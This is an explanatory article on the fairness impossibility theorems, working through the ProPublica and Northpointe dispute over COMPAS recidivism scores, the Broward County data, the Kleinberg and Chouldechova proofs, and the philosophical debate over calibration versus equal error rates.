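# The fairness impossibility theorems that followed ProPublica's "Machine Bias"

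## What ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about

The fairness impossibility theorems, which several groups of researchers proved in 2016 and 2017, concern scores that predict how people will behave. They show, roughly, that when two groups have the predicted outcome at different rates, an imperfect score cannot meet every reasonable statistical standard of equal treatment at once. The work grew out of a public argument over COMPAS, a score that some courts in the United States use to estimate the chance that a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, replied that the score was equally predictive for Black and white defendants. Both sides used the same records and their arithmetic largely agrees, but they disagreed, mostly, about which fractions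 matter when judging whether the score is fair.

### The score and the Broward County records

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) described it as a product built on 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. The questions cover, for example, whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take drugs. None asks about race, and Northpointe does not publish its formula. The company, which now trades as equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 article, that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

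Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Judges in some states see the scores at sentencing. Broward County, Florida, uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica picked Broward County because it is large and Florida has strong open-records laws. According to ProPublica's methods paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. They matched these people by name and date of birth to criminal records running to 1 April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% had errors. Then they looked for a new arrest or charge within two years, for a crime committed after the one that had led to the score. They counted misdemeanours but excluded traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests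 for missing a court date. Throughout this dispute, "reoffended" is shorthand for having such an arrest or charge on record.

### One table, two sets of totals

In its most widely reported comparison, ProPublica counted any score of 5 or more as high risk. This sorts the defendants into four boxes, and each box in the table gives the number of Black defendants first and white defendants second.

| Black / white defendants | Labelled low risk | Labelled high risk | Total |
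|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 990 / 1,139 | 805 / 349 | 1,795 / 1,488 |
| Reoffended | 532 / 461 | 1,369 / 505 | 1,901 / 966 |
| Total | 1,522 / 1,600 | 2,174 / 854 | 3,696 / 2,454 |

ProPublica read the table along its rows, comparing Black and white defendants who had the same outcome. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have the high-risk label. This share, the false positive rate, was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have the low-risk label, with a false negative rate of 48%, compared with 28% for Black defendants. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the term "error rate balance" for equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, a condition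 that COMPAS failed here.

In its technical report of July 2016, Northpointe calculated rates down the columns of the same table. A judge knows a defendant's label but not whether the defendant will reoffend, and so wants to know how often people with that label reoffend. This share, the positive predictive value, was 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854). A score has predictive parity when its positive predictive value at a given cutoff is the same across groups, and Northpointe argued that COMPAS approximately met this standard. The company dismissed ProPublica's error rates as of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency", a phrase ProPublica quoted in response.

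Both sides accept that there were 805 Black and 349 white false positives. ProPublica divides each count by the number of defendants in that group who did not reoffend, which gives a higher error rate for Black defendants. Northpointe divides it by the number in that group who were labelled high risk, which gives a higher rate for white defendants (41%, compared with 37% for Black defendants). The two methods also rank the groups in opposite orders for errors in the low-risk label. Among defendants labelled low risk, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended.

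The wording of the original article made this harder to see. Its table had a row headed "Labeled Higher Risk, But Didn't Re-Offend", with 23.5% for white and 44.9% for Black defendants, and a reader could easily take those as shares of the people labelled higher risk. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had presented one kind of error as if it were the other. ProPublica denied this, but made that mistake in its main reply, writing that 45% of Black "higher risk" defendants were misclassified. The counts printed just above that sentence were right, and they give a figure of 37%.

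The flip comes from a difference in base rates, the share of each group that has the predicted outcome. Chouldechova used the same 6,150 people as the table and reports base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. equivant's undated *Response to ProPublica* still gives as the company's leading objection that ProPublica chose statistics that didn't account for the different base rates. The company appears to have issued no newer statement on the dispute since the start of 2024. The theorems address how much the two readings must differ when base rates differ.

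### The case from calibration

A second defence of COMPAS came from outside Northpointe. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, published in September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued that people who design educational and psychological tests settled long ago how to check a test for bias. The check, called calibration across groups, is whether a given score goes with the same outcome rate in each group. Unlike predictive parity, which pools everyone above one cutoff, calibration is checked at each score separately.

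They reran ProPublica's data on 5,278 people and found that white and Black defendants with the same risk rating had new arrests at similar rates. Among defendants rated high risk, 73% of the white and 75% of the Black defendants had a new arrest. For medium risk the figures were 53% and 56%, and for low risk 29% and 35%. Adding race to a regression that already contained the score did not significantly improve the prediction. The score also ranked people about equally well in both groups. In each, a randomly chosen person with a new arrest had a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one about 70% of the time. *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found similar rates at a single score, with 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffending.

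The evidence for calibration is good, though not perfect. The largest gap, six points in the low-risk band, means that a low rating slightly understated the recorded risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. The positive predictive values were 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants because the Black defendants above ProPublica's cutoff tended to have higher scores. In Flores and colleagues' counts, 46% of them scored 8 to 10, against 32% of the white defendants. Pooling the medium and high bands therefore produces a higher average reoffending rate for Black defendants, even if each score means much the same for everyone.

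Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe developed the recidivism scale for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested it on people awaiting trial. That is true, but Broward County was using it on people awaiting trial, so the objection applies at least as much to the county as to the reporters. The researchers also pointed out that COMPAS gives graded risks, and that nobody should expect it to determine who will and will not reoffend. This seems right about the score but less obviously right about the decision, since a judge has to either release a defendant or not.

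### ProPublica's answers

ProPublica stood by its findings. It answered mainly that Northpointe had described the score from the judge's perspective, and that the score looks different to a defendant. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high-risk label anyway, which was 45% or 23% depending on race. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still biased from the defendant's. Northpointe's reply does not really answer this point, because it shows that the company's own measure is sensible but not that the defendant's measure is a bad one.

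Some of ProPublica's supporting arguments are weaker. It concluded that COMPAS overestimated risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants, because the score put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group when only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. But the share of people above a cutoff depends on where the cutoff is. With a cutoff of 8, only 27% of Black and 11% of white defendants in Flores and colleagues' sample fall above it, far below the share who reoffended in either group. The same reasoning would then imply that the score underestimates risk for both groups.

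ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, which measure how much a high-risk label raises the odds that someone will reoffend. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica inferred that, among defendants with higher scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. But in its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The label raises the odds by a larger factor for white defendants, but from a lower starting point.

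ProPublica's regression deserves more weight. It adjusted for age, sex, criminal history, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score. Flores and colleagues thought it odd to explain a score by something that happened after it. ProPublica answered that it was testing whether race was associated with higher scores when other things were equal, not trying to predict anything. Chouldechova ran a cleaner version, using only people who did not reoffend. The odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before any adjustment, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge. Those factors account for a good part of the gap in false positives, but a substantial part remains.

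### The quarrel over the cutoff

Northpointe objected that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by grouping medium scores with high ones. ProPublica replied that, according to Northpointe's own user guide, medium and high scores "garner more interest from supervision agencies" than low ones. ProPublica also repeated the analysis counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 16% of Black defendants and 5% of white defendants then had the high-risk label, which raised the ratio from about two to one to about three to one.

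Flores and colleagues recommend running the test both with and without medium scores counted as predictions of reoffending. They found false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants when they counted medium scores, and 14% and 5% when they counted only high scores. They took the lower rates as a sign that ProPublica's result depended on its method. At the higher cutoff, the ratio between the two groups' rates grows, but the gap in percentage points falls by about half. The higher cutoff also misses far more of the people who reoffend. In Flores and colleagues' sample, it missed 62% of Black reoffenders and 80% of white reoffenders.

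Chouldechova plotted the error rates at every possible cutoff and found them unequal across the range. Studies that Chouldechova cites treat missing a reoffender as 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which is hard to reconcile with such a high cutoff. The cutoff changes the size of the disparity ProPublica found, but no reasonable cutoff eliminates it.

### A mistake in the data

Figures vary slightly between papers because the papers use different samples and outcomes. Flores and colleagues, for example, included only people whose score ProPublica could match to a particular case. In most of their analysis, Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied 3,377 people and used new arrests for violent crime as the outcome. The data also contain an error that went unnoticed for three years.

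Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in ProPublica's two-year data by plotting people according to their COMPAS screening date. ProPublica's records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica should have excluded everyone screened after that date, but it excluded only those who had not reoffended. The two-year file therefore wrongly included 998 people, all of them reoffenders.

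Removing the 998 people lowers the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The rate falls from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. Positive predictive value drops from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 had high-risk labels about as often as the other reoffenders.

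Correcting ProPublica's mistake therefore leaves its central finding intact but slightly weakens Northpointe's. The gap in positive predictive value widens from four points to six, and about half of the white defendants labelled high risk did not reoffend. The difference between the two base rates, which the theorems depend on, stays at 12 or 13 points. Barenstein notes that Northpointe and Flores and colleagues both missed the mistake, although both had searched ProPublica's work for errors.

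### Arrests as a stand-in for offending

A harder problem is that the records show only arrests and charges, and many offences lead to neither. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Presumably, some people in the "did not reoffend" row did reoffend, and some predictions counted as false positives were correct. This might matter little to the comparison if it happened equally often in both groups, but tests of fairness on these data may mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often.

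The gap in recorded reoffending could arise even if both groups reoffended at the same rate. For example, if 60% of each group reoffended, and police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the records would show base rates of 51% and 39%, the same as in the Broward data. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the Broward data alone cannot rule it out.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues share this worry. They write that heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods might lead to more arrests of Black people than of white people who commit the same crime, and that a score trained on such records would understate the risk that white defendants pose. They think the distortion is smaller for violent crime, because Skeem and Lowenkamp found that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences is in line with victims' reports about their attackers and people's survey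 answers about their own offending.

The comparison with victims' reports offers some reassurance about violent arrests, and the disparity appears there too. With violent crime as the outcome, ProPublica found false positive rates of 38% for Black and 18% for white defendants, and its counts give base rates of about 14% and 9%. But the better-known figures of 45% and 23% use a much broader outcome, which includes offences as minor as driving with an expired licence. How often such offences lead to arrest depends a good deal on where the police look, and the comparison with victims' reports does not cover them.

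The theorems hold whichever outcome one chooses. They show what follows if the recorded base rates differ, whatever the reason, so they can't establish whether the gap between 51% and 39% comes from offending or from policing.

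## Why a calibrated score cannot treat both outcomes evenly

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, released four months after ProPublica's article, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) wrote both sides' standards as conditions on one mathematical model. They proved that a score can meet all the conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the two groups have equal base rates.

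### The model and its conditions

Kleinberg and colleagues' model describes each person by a feature vector, which contains whatever a decision-maker knows about them, such as age, criminal record and answers to a questionnaire. The scoring procedure cannot distinguish people who share a feature vector, although some of them will reoffend and others will not. The model assumes that the exact fraction who will reoffend is available to the procedure. No real tool has this information, but the assumption strengthens the result because the limits then apply even to a score built on perfect statistics.

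A score sorts people into bins according to their features. Each bin has a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability for everyone in it. The sorting may be partly random, so two people with the same features can end up in different bins. COMPAS has ten bins, scored 1 to 10. These scores aren't probabilities, but Raghavan (2024) points out in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that one can convert each score to a probability by taking the share of people with that score who reoffend.

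Positives are people who have the predicted outcome, here a new arrest, and negatives are people who do not. Calibration within groups holds if, in each group, a fraction v of the people with a score of v are positives. For example, 60% of the Black defendants with a score of 0.6 must be arrested again, and so must 60% of the white defendants with that score. Balance for the negative class holds if negatives have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class holds if positives do.

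If calibration fails, a judge has a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. If balance for the negative class fails, people in one group who will not reoffend get undeservedly higher scores, on average, than their counterparts in the other. The balance conditions extend ProPublica's comparison from labels to graded scores. When a score can only be 0 or 1, the average score of people who do not reoffend is the false positive rate.

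### The proof

Suppose a group of N people includes μ positives. If the score is calibrated, the scores in each bin add up to the number of positives in that bin. For example, if ten people each have a score of 0.6, their scores total 6, and six of them are positives. The scores of the whole group must therefore add up to μ.

Now split the same total by outcome. If negatives have an average score of x and positives an average score of y, then the N − μ negatives contribute (N − μ)x and the μ positives contribute μy. This gives one equation for each group:

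(N − μ)x + μy = μ

The balance conditions make x and y the same in both groups, so one pair of values must satisfy both equations. Suppose each group has 100 people, with 50 positives in the first and 40 in the second. The first group's equation is 50x + 50y = 50, or x + y = 1. The second group's is 60x + 40y = 40, or 1.5x + y = 1. Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.5x = 0, so x = 0 and y = 1. Because scores range from 0 to 1, every negative must score exactly 0 and every positive exactly 1, which is perfect prediction.

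A less accurate score has to violate one of the conditions. For example, a calibrated score for the same two groups might take only two values, 0.6 and 0.2.

| | Group with 50 positives | Group with 40 positives |
|---|---|---|
| People scoring 0.6 | 75, of whom 45 are positives | 50, of whom 30 are positives |
| People scoring 0.2 | 25, of whom 5 are positives | 50, of whom 10 are positives |
| Average score of positives | 0.56 | 0.50 |
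| Average score of negatives | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Each score means the same thing in both groups. But the group with more positives has more people in the upper bin, and 40% of the people in that bin are negatives. That group's negatives therefore have higher average scores than the other group's negatives, and the same is true of its positives. The same pattern appears in COMPAS, where Black defendants are the group with the higher base rate.

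### Exceptions and reach

If prediction is perfect, all three conditions hold whatever the base rates are. If the base rates are equal, the two groups have the same equation, and giving everyone the base rate as their score meets every condition, though such a score is useless. Equal base rates allow a more informative score to meet the conditions but don't guarantee that one exists. Kleinberg and colleagues show that one exists only if some informative calibrated score gives the first group's positives an average score at least as high as the second group's positives, and another does the reverse. Mixing the two scores in the right proportions then removes the difference.

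Raghavan traces the problem to "the very act of predicting risk". The proof applies however the scores were produced, so a judge who estimates risk by intuition faces the same limit as a computer program. A judge who only sorts people into "release" and "detain" is using two bins. Letting the score use race doesn't help, because race can be built into the model by splitting every feature vector in two, one version for each group, and the equations stay the same. The result also applies outside courts. If more women than men carry a disease, any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of carrying it will break at least one of the conditions.

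The proof also doesn't need full calibration, only the group's total score. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports a 2024 result by Stewart and colleagues that requires even less. The average score can differ from the base rate, as long as it differs by the same amount in both groups. The gap between the groups' average scores then still equals the gap between their base rates. Under the balance conditions, the gap in average scores is also the base-rate gap multiplied by y − x, so y − x must be 1, which again means perfect prediction.

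The theorem concerns only average scores, but a court usually acts on a cutoff. Raghavan cites work by Reich and Vijaykumar showing that applying a cutoff to a calibrated score can still produce equal error rates.

### How much slack helps

No real score meets such conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. It allows a proportional error ε in each condition. The number of positives in each bin may differ by a factor of up to 1 ± ε from what the score implies, and the average scores of the two groups may differ by the same factor. In that case, either the base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or positives in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

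f(ε) = √ε · max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a slack of 1%, f is 0.1 × 1.05, or 0.105. ProPublica's data show a gap of about 12 points between base rates, which is larger than f, so positives would need an average score of at least 0.895. COMPAS falls far short of that. But once the slack exceeds about 1.2%, f rises above 0.12 and the theorem as stated no longer constrains such a case. A slack of 1.2% would allow an average score of 0.400 in one group and 0.405 in the other, and few people would call a score unfair over a difference of that size, or even one several times larger.

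The exact equation rearranges to x = μ(1 − y)/(N − μ), so the average score of the negatives is the group's odds of being positive, multiplied by 1 − y. If a calibrated score gives positives the same average, y, in both groups, the averages for negatives must differ by the ratio of the two groups' odds. With base rates of 51% and 39%, negatives in the first group must score 63% higher on average than negatives in the second, unless the score is perfect. That difference exceeds any reasonable tolerance. A more accurate score shrinks it in absolute terms, since 1 − y gets smaller.

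A newer approximate version by Matsui Smola and Smola is also loose for gaps of this size. It applies to a calibrated score that passes m optimally chosen tests of whether positives in both groups have similar scores, and likewise for negatives. The average distance between score and outcome is then at most 1/(√(m + 1) × gap in base rates). That distance can never exceed 1, so with a 12-point gap the bound adds no information until the score has passed 69 tests.

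### How Kleinberg and colleagues read the dispute

Kleinberg and colleagues interpret ProPublica as showing that COMPAS violates the two balance conditions, and ProPublica's critics as showing that it is calibrated. They explicitly decline to recommend how to resolve such conflicts, but their wording still leans slightly towards calibration. They call calibration "clearly crucial" for a risk tool, while they say it "may still be important to know" that the tool fails the balance conditions.

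The theorem explains why there had to be some disparity, but it doesn't justify the size of the one ProPublica found. A calibrated score that predicted better could have had a smaller disparity.

### Dropping a condition

If calibration is not required, both balance conditions are easy to meet, for example by giving everyone the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues point to simultaneous work by Hardt, Price and Srebro on finding accurate yes/no predictions with equal error rates. Without calibration, though, a given score or label may correspond to different reoffending rates among Black and white defendants.

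Kleinberg and colleagues left open when a score can stay calibrated and meet just one of the balance conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues answered this in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). If the calibrated scores for both groups are already as good as the data allow, the only way to equalise one kind of error is to make the score worse for the group with less of it. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated, and the group's errors rise with the share of scores replaced. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method that keeps calibration and equalises this error makes fewer mistakes.

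Even this works only up to a point, because the least informative calibrated score gives everyone their group's base rate. In the table above, negatives average 0.44 in the first group and 0.33 in the second. Giving everyone in the second group the base rate raises the average for its negatives only to 0.40, so the negatives' averages can't match. The positives' averages can match, but only if everyone in the first group scores 0.5, which makes the score uninformative within that group.

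Pleiss and colleagues ran into the same obstacle with COMPAS. To equalise the average scores of people who did not reoffend, they would have needed a score for white defendants that was worse than giving them all the base rate. In a second dataset, on predicting incomes, they could equalise false negatives between women and men, but this widened the gap in false positives. The adjustment did little harm only in a third dataset, on heart disease, where they weighted false negatives three times as heavily as false positives and the two age groups' weighted error rates were nearly equal to begin with. If two different weightings of the errors must both be equal across groups, the original theorem applies again, and only perfect prediction can meet the requirement. They advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates rather than looking for a compromise.

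At least for scores like COMPAS, calibration seems incompatible with treating both outcomes evenly. One compromise is to keep the score calibrated and equalize only one type of error between groups. Even where this is feasible, it helps nobody in the group with more errors and only adds errors in the other group, for people chosen at random.

Yes/no predictions are slightly less constrained than calibrated scores. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie (2025) examined seven common definitions that each require one statistic, such as the false positive rate, positive predictive value or overall accuracy, to be equal across groups. They found twelve combinations to which none of the remaining definitions can be added. Seven are pairs and five are triples, so no four of the definitions are compatible. They count a combination as possible only if, for a range of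 different base rates, every entry in both groups' tables can vary over some range. This rule excludes combinations that work only when base rates are equal, but it still allows predictions no better than chance. They also warn that, on some datasets, satisfying a combination would severely limit how well the system performs for one group.

Matsui Smola and Smola reach a harsher conclusion because they compare more demanding conditions. The first requires scores to have the same distribution in both groups, the second requires this among positives and among negatives separately, and the third requires each score to mean the same thing in both groups. When base rates differ, one pair of these conditions cannot be satisfied by any score, and a score that satisfies either of the other pairs must be perfect or useless. Their main theorem is that no finite list of criteria can certify a model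 as fair, because if the groups' data differ in any way, some further comparison will be unequal. This is true, but it counts every unequal average as a violation of fairness, even a difference in average age, which hardly anyone would call unfair in itself.

### Whether fairness requires all three conditions

The theorem poses a moral dilemma only if fairness requires both calibration and balance. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that it requires calibration at most. In Hedden's example, each person gets a coin and a place in one of two rooms, both at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and the predictor uses that chance as its score. This seems perfectly fair, since the predictor ignores the rooms and no other method could predict better.

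Room A holds 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Each label is the coin's chance of heads, and the predictor uses it as the person's score. If the coins land heads in exactly the labelled proportions, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. People who get heads have an average score of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B, while people who get tails average 0.31 and 0.48. If the predictor says "heads" for every label above 0.5, the false positive rates are 30% and 40% and the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden lists, the predictor satisfies only calibration within groups.

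This is a strong argument against requiring every fair prediction to satisfy balance, but it only partly supports Northpointe. The positive predictive values are 75% and 60%, so the company's own standard, predictive parity, fails along with ProPublica's. The example is also a problem for *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026), which makes equal predictive values the only test of whether a procedure discriminates.

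Hedden grants that breaking one of the ten criteria may still be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can feed into an unjust decision. Calibration survives the example, but that doesn't prove fairness requires it. Hedden's separate argument for calibration is that without it, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group. But calibration can conflict with the requirement to ignore group membership. If the coins had no labels, and we knew only that coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and coins in room B 30%, a predictor would have to use the room to be calibrated. Hedden would be inclined to give up the requirement to ignore groups. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, challenges calibration too, arguing that in ordinary hiring we do not consider a lack of it unfair bias.

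Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's predictor uses a fact about each person's own coin, whereas COMPAS scores a defendant by what similar people did. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times and count the new offences, as one could toss a coin a thousand times and count the heads. They compare this to car insurance, where setting a driver's premium from that driver's own record treats the driver as an individual, but setting it from the accidents of other people of the same age does not. They hold that the second practice is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, such as preventing serious harm. Even then, fairness might require the burden of mistakes to be proportionate across groups, and equal error rates could be how to measure this.

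Their logic is sound, since a counterexample from one kind of prediction can't show that a condition is unnecessary for another. But they establish only that equal error rates might be required. Hedden also has a version of the example that covers predictions based on other people's records. In it, defendants scored by any calibrated tool for predicting reoffending are sent into two rooms at random. The average scores may well be unbalanced, yet the tool isn't unfair to anyone because of their room. If judging people by others' records is wrong, it is equally wrong in both rooms. Whether imbalance matters is harder to settle when the groups are races. Hedden accepts that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and influences the features used in a prediction.

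People disagree partly because they are judging different things. Raghavan describes the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's argument that calibration concerns what to believe about someone, while fairness concerns how to act. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. Raghavan finds no consensus among philosophers or lawyers, and suggests that unequal errors may trouble us less when a high score brings someone support instead of punishment.

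*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) bases the choice of condition on how the score is used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for a decision to detain, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets. This approach is sensible but limited, because Broward County's use of COMPAS fits two of these descriptions: a judge interprets the score, and the defendant may go to jail because of it.

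## How unequal base rates force unequal error rates

In a paper first posted in October 2016 and published in 2017, Chouldechova proved a companion to Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem that applies to high-risk and low-risk labels instead of scores. The proof uses only the four boxes of ProPublica's table. If two groups have different base rates and a high-risk label is right equally often in both, then their false positive rates, their false negative rates or both must differ.

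### From the table to an identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them reoffend. If the false negative rate is FNR, then pN(1 − FNR) of the people who reoffend have the high-risk label. If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true one. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are two false positives for every three true positives. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

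FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of labels, whether a computer or a judge assigned them. The first factor is the group's odds of reoffending, which the designer of a score can't change. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, their false positive rates must be in the same ratio as their odds.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, the PPV is 0.6 in both and the FNR is 0.4 in both.

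| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffend and have the high-risk label | 306 | 234 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Do not reoffend but have the high-risk label | 204 | 156 |
| False positive rate | 42% | 26% |

The actual false positive rate in Broward County was 1.91 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, whereas the base rates alone would give a ratio of 1.63. Black defendants' slightly higher PPV lowers the ratio by 15%, and their lower false negative rate raises it by 38%. The unequal base rates ruled out having both equal error rates and equal PPVs, but they did not determine how the imbalance would split between false positives and false negatives, or the size of the gap that ProPublica reported.

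The criteria can also agree when the PPV is 1, even if base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Nobody is then wrongly labelled high risk, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and the false negative rates can be equal at any level. For example, a label given to half the people who reoffend in each group, and to nobody else, has predictive parity and error rate balance although it misses half the reoffenders. Chouldechova excluded this case in the first version of the paper by requiring a PPV strictly between 0 and 1. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* omits it and allows only equal base rates or a perfect classifier.

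The exception doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, because their calibration condition also covers people labeled low-risk. With base rates of 51% and 39%, 34% of the people labeled low-risk in this example would reoffend in the first group and 24% in the second. The exception also matters little in practice, because no real risk tool is always right about the people it labels high-risk.

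### Why calibration does not guarantee predictive parity

The first version of the paper also mistakenly stated that a calibrated score must have equal PPVs across groups. Chouldechova corrected this in 2017. As the COMPAS figures showed, pooling everyone above a cutoff gives a higher PPV to the group with a larger share of its high-risk people at the top scores. Suppose the scores above the cutoff are 0.5 and 0.8, and people with those scores reoffend at rates of 50% and 80% in both groups. If half of one group's high-risk people score 0.8 but only a quarter of the other's do, the PPVs are 65% and 57.5%.

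A calibrated score can therefore fail to meet the identity's premise of equal PPVs at a particular cutoff, but COMPAS mostly meets it. Chouldechova found that its PPVs were approximately equal with scores of 5 and above counted as high risk, and at every higher cutoff. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a similar example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%. The two groups' PPVs are nearly equal, and their error rates differ at every cutoff.

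### The gap among similar defendants

Changing the cutoff does not remove the gap in error rates. To test whether differences in criminal records explained the gap, Chouldechova compared defendants with similar numbers of prior offences. In both groups, false positive rates were higher for people with longer records, but a considerable gap remained among people with few priors. It also remained among people facing a misdemeanour charge, the least serious kind.

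Her regression on people who did not reoffend supports the same conclusion. Each prior offence raised the odds of a high-risk label by about a third, and being ten years older cut them by more than half. But adjusting for such factors only lowered the odds ratio between Black and white defendants from 2.6 to 1.72, which is a little under half of the gap on the regression's logarithmic scale.

This makes it hard to attribute the whole disparity to longer records or more serious charges. But it doesn't show that the score uses race itself as a risk factor, because COMPAS draws on many answers that the regression leaves out. The identity also applies within any subgroup, so if Black and white defendants with the same record still have different recorded reoffending rates, some imbalance will persist among them. All of these comparisons use arrests and charges as a proxy for offending, which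 Chouldechova calls a key limitation.

### What the labels could cost defendants

An unequal error rate harms someone only if the label affects what happens to them. Chouldechova modelled this with a simple rule, in which people labelled low risk receive a minimum penalty, t_min, and people labelled high risk receive a maximum penalty, t_max. The average penalty in any set of people is then t_min plus (t_max − t_min) times the share of them with the high-risk label. Among people who do not reoffend, that share is the false positive rate. The average extra penalty for Black defendants who do not reoffend is therefore

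(t_max − t_min)(FPR_b − FPR_w)

where b and w stand for Black and white defendants. If the penalty ranges from 0 to 12 months, the false positive rates in ProPublica's table give an average of 5.4 months for Black defendants and 2.8 months for white defendants, a difference of 2.6 months. Among people who do reoffend, the difference depends on the false negative rates instead, and Black defendants receive 2.4 months more. When the minimum is zero, a Black defendant who will not reoffend is also about twice as likely as a white one to be locked up at all.

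Chouldechova also proved a limit on these differences. At any cutoff, the gap in average penalties is at most the penalty range multiplied by the share of the two groups' score distributions that does not overlap. That share is 24.5% for all Black and white defendants in the data, regardless of outcome. At ProPublica's cutoff, the groups' rates of high-risk labels differed by 24.0 points, very close to the largest overall gap possible.

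Because a rule with only two penalties may seem too crude, she also tested one in which the penalty rises steadily with each point of the score. She matched the Broward charges to sentencing ranges from Pennsylvania, where the law allows judges to use risk scores, and assumed everyone had the same prior record. Under both rules, Black defendants had longer average sentences than white defendants with the same outcome at every charge level except the most serious, which included too few people to compare.

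These sentences are hypothetical, and real judges can depart from a score. The model also assumes that a high score brings punishment. Some agencies use scores to decide who gets help, and in those cases a false positive may benefit the person scored. But where a high score leads to a harsher penalty, the calculation shows that error rates determine how much more one group's non-reoffenders will be punished than the other's, contrary to Northpointe's complaint that error rates are of no practical use.

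### Chouldechova's reading and her three remedies

Chouldechova calls the gaps that ProPublica found "a direct consequence" of using a score with predictive parity on groups that reoffend at different rates. This is slightly too strong, since predictive parity would have allowed a smaller gap in false positives, though with more missed reoffenders. She doesn't use this explanation to excuse the gaps. She describes fairness as a social and ethical concept, and argues that a score can satisfy a statistical standard and still cause disparate impact, meaning unintended and disproportionate harm to one group.

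A score's designer can't choose the base rates, so Chouldechova considers two other options, both of which keep the PPVs equal. The first is to equalise the false positive rates and let the false negative rates differ. In Broward, the score would then have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. The second is to equalise the false negative rates and let the false positive rates differ. If Black defendants had the white defendants' PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rate would be 38% by the identity, still far above the white rate of 23%. Chouldechova thinks both options may be undesirable, because reducing the disparity among people who reoffend can increase it among people who don't, and vice versa.

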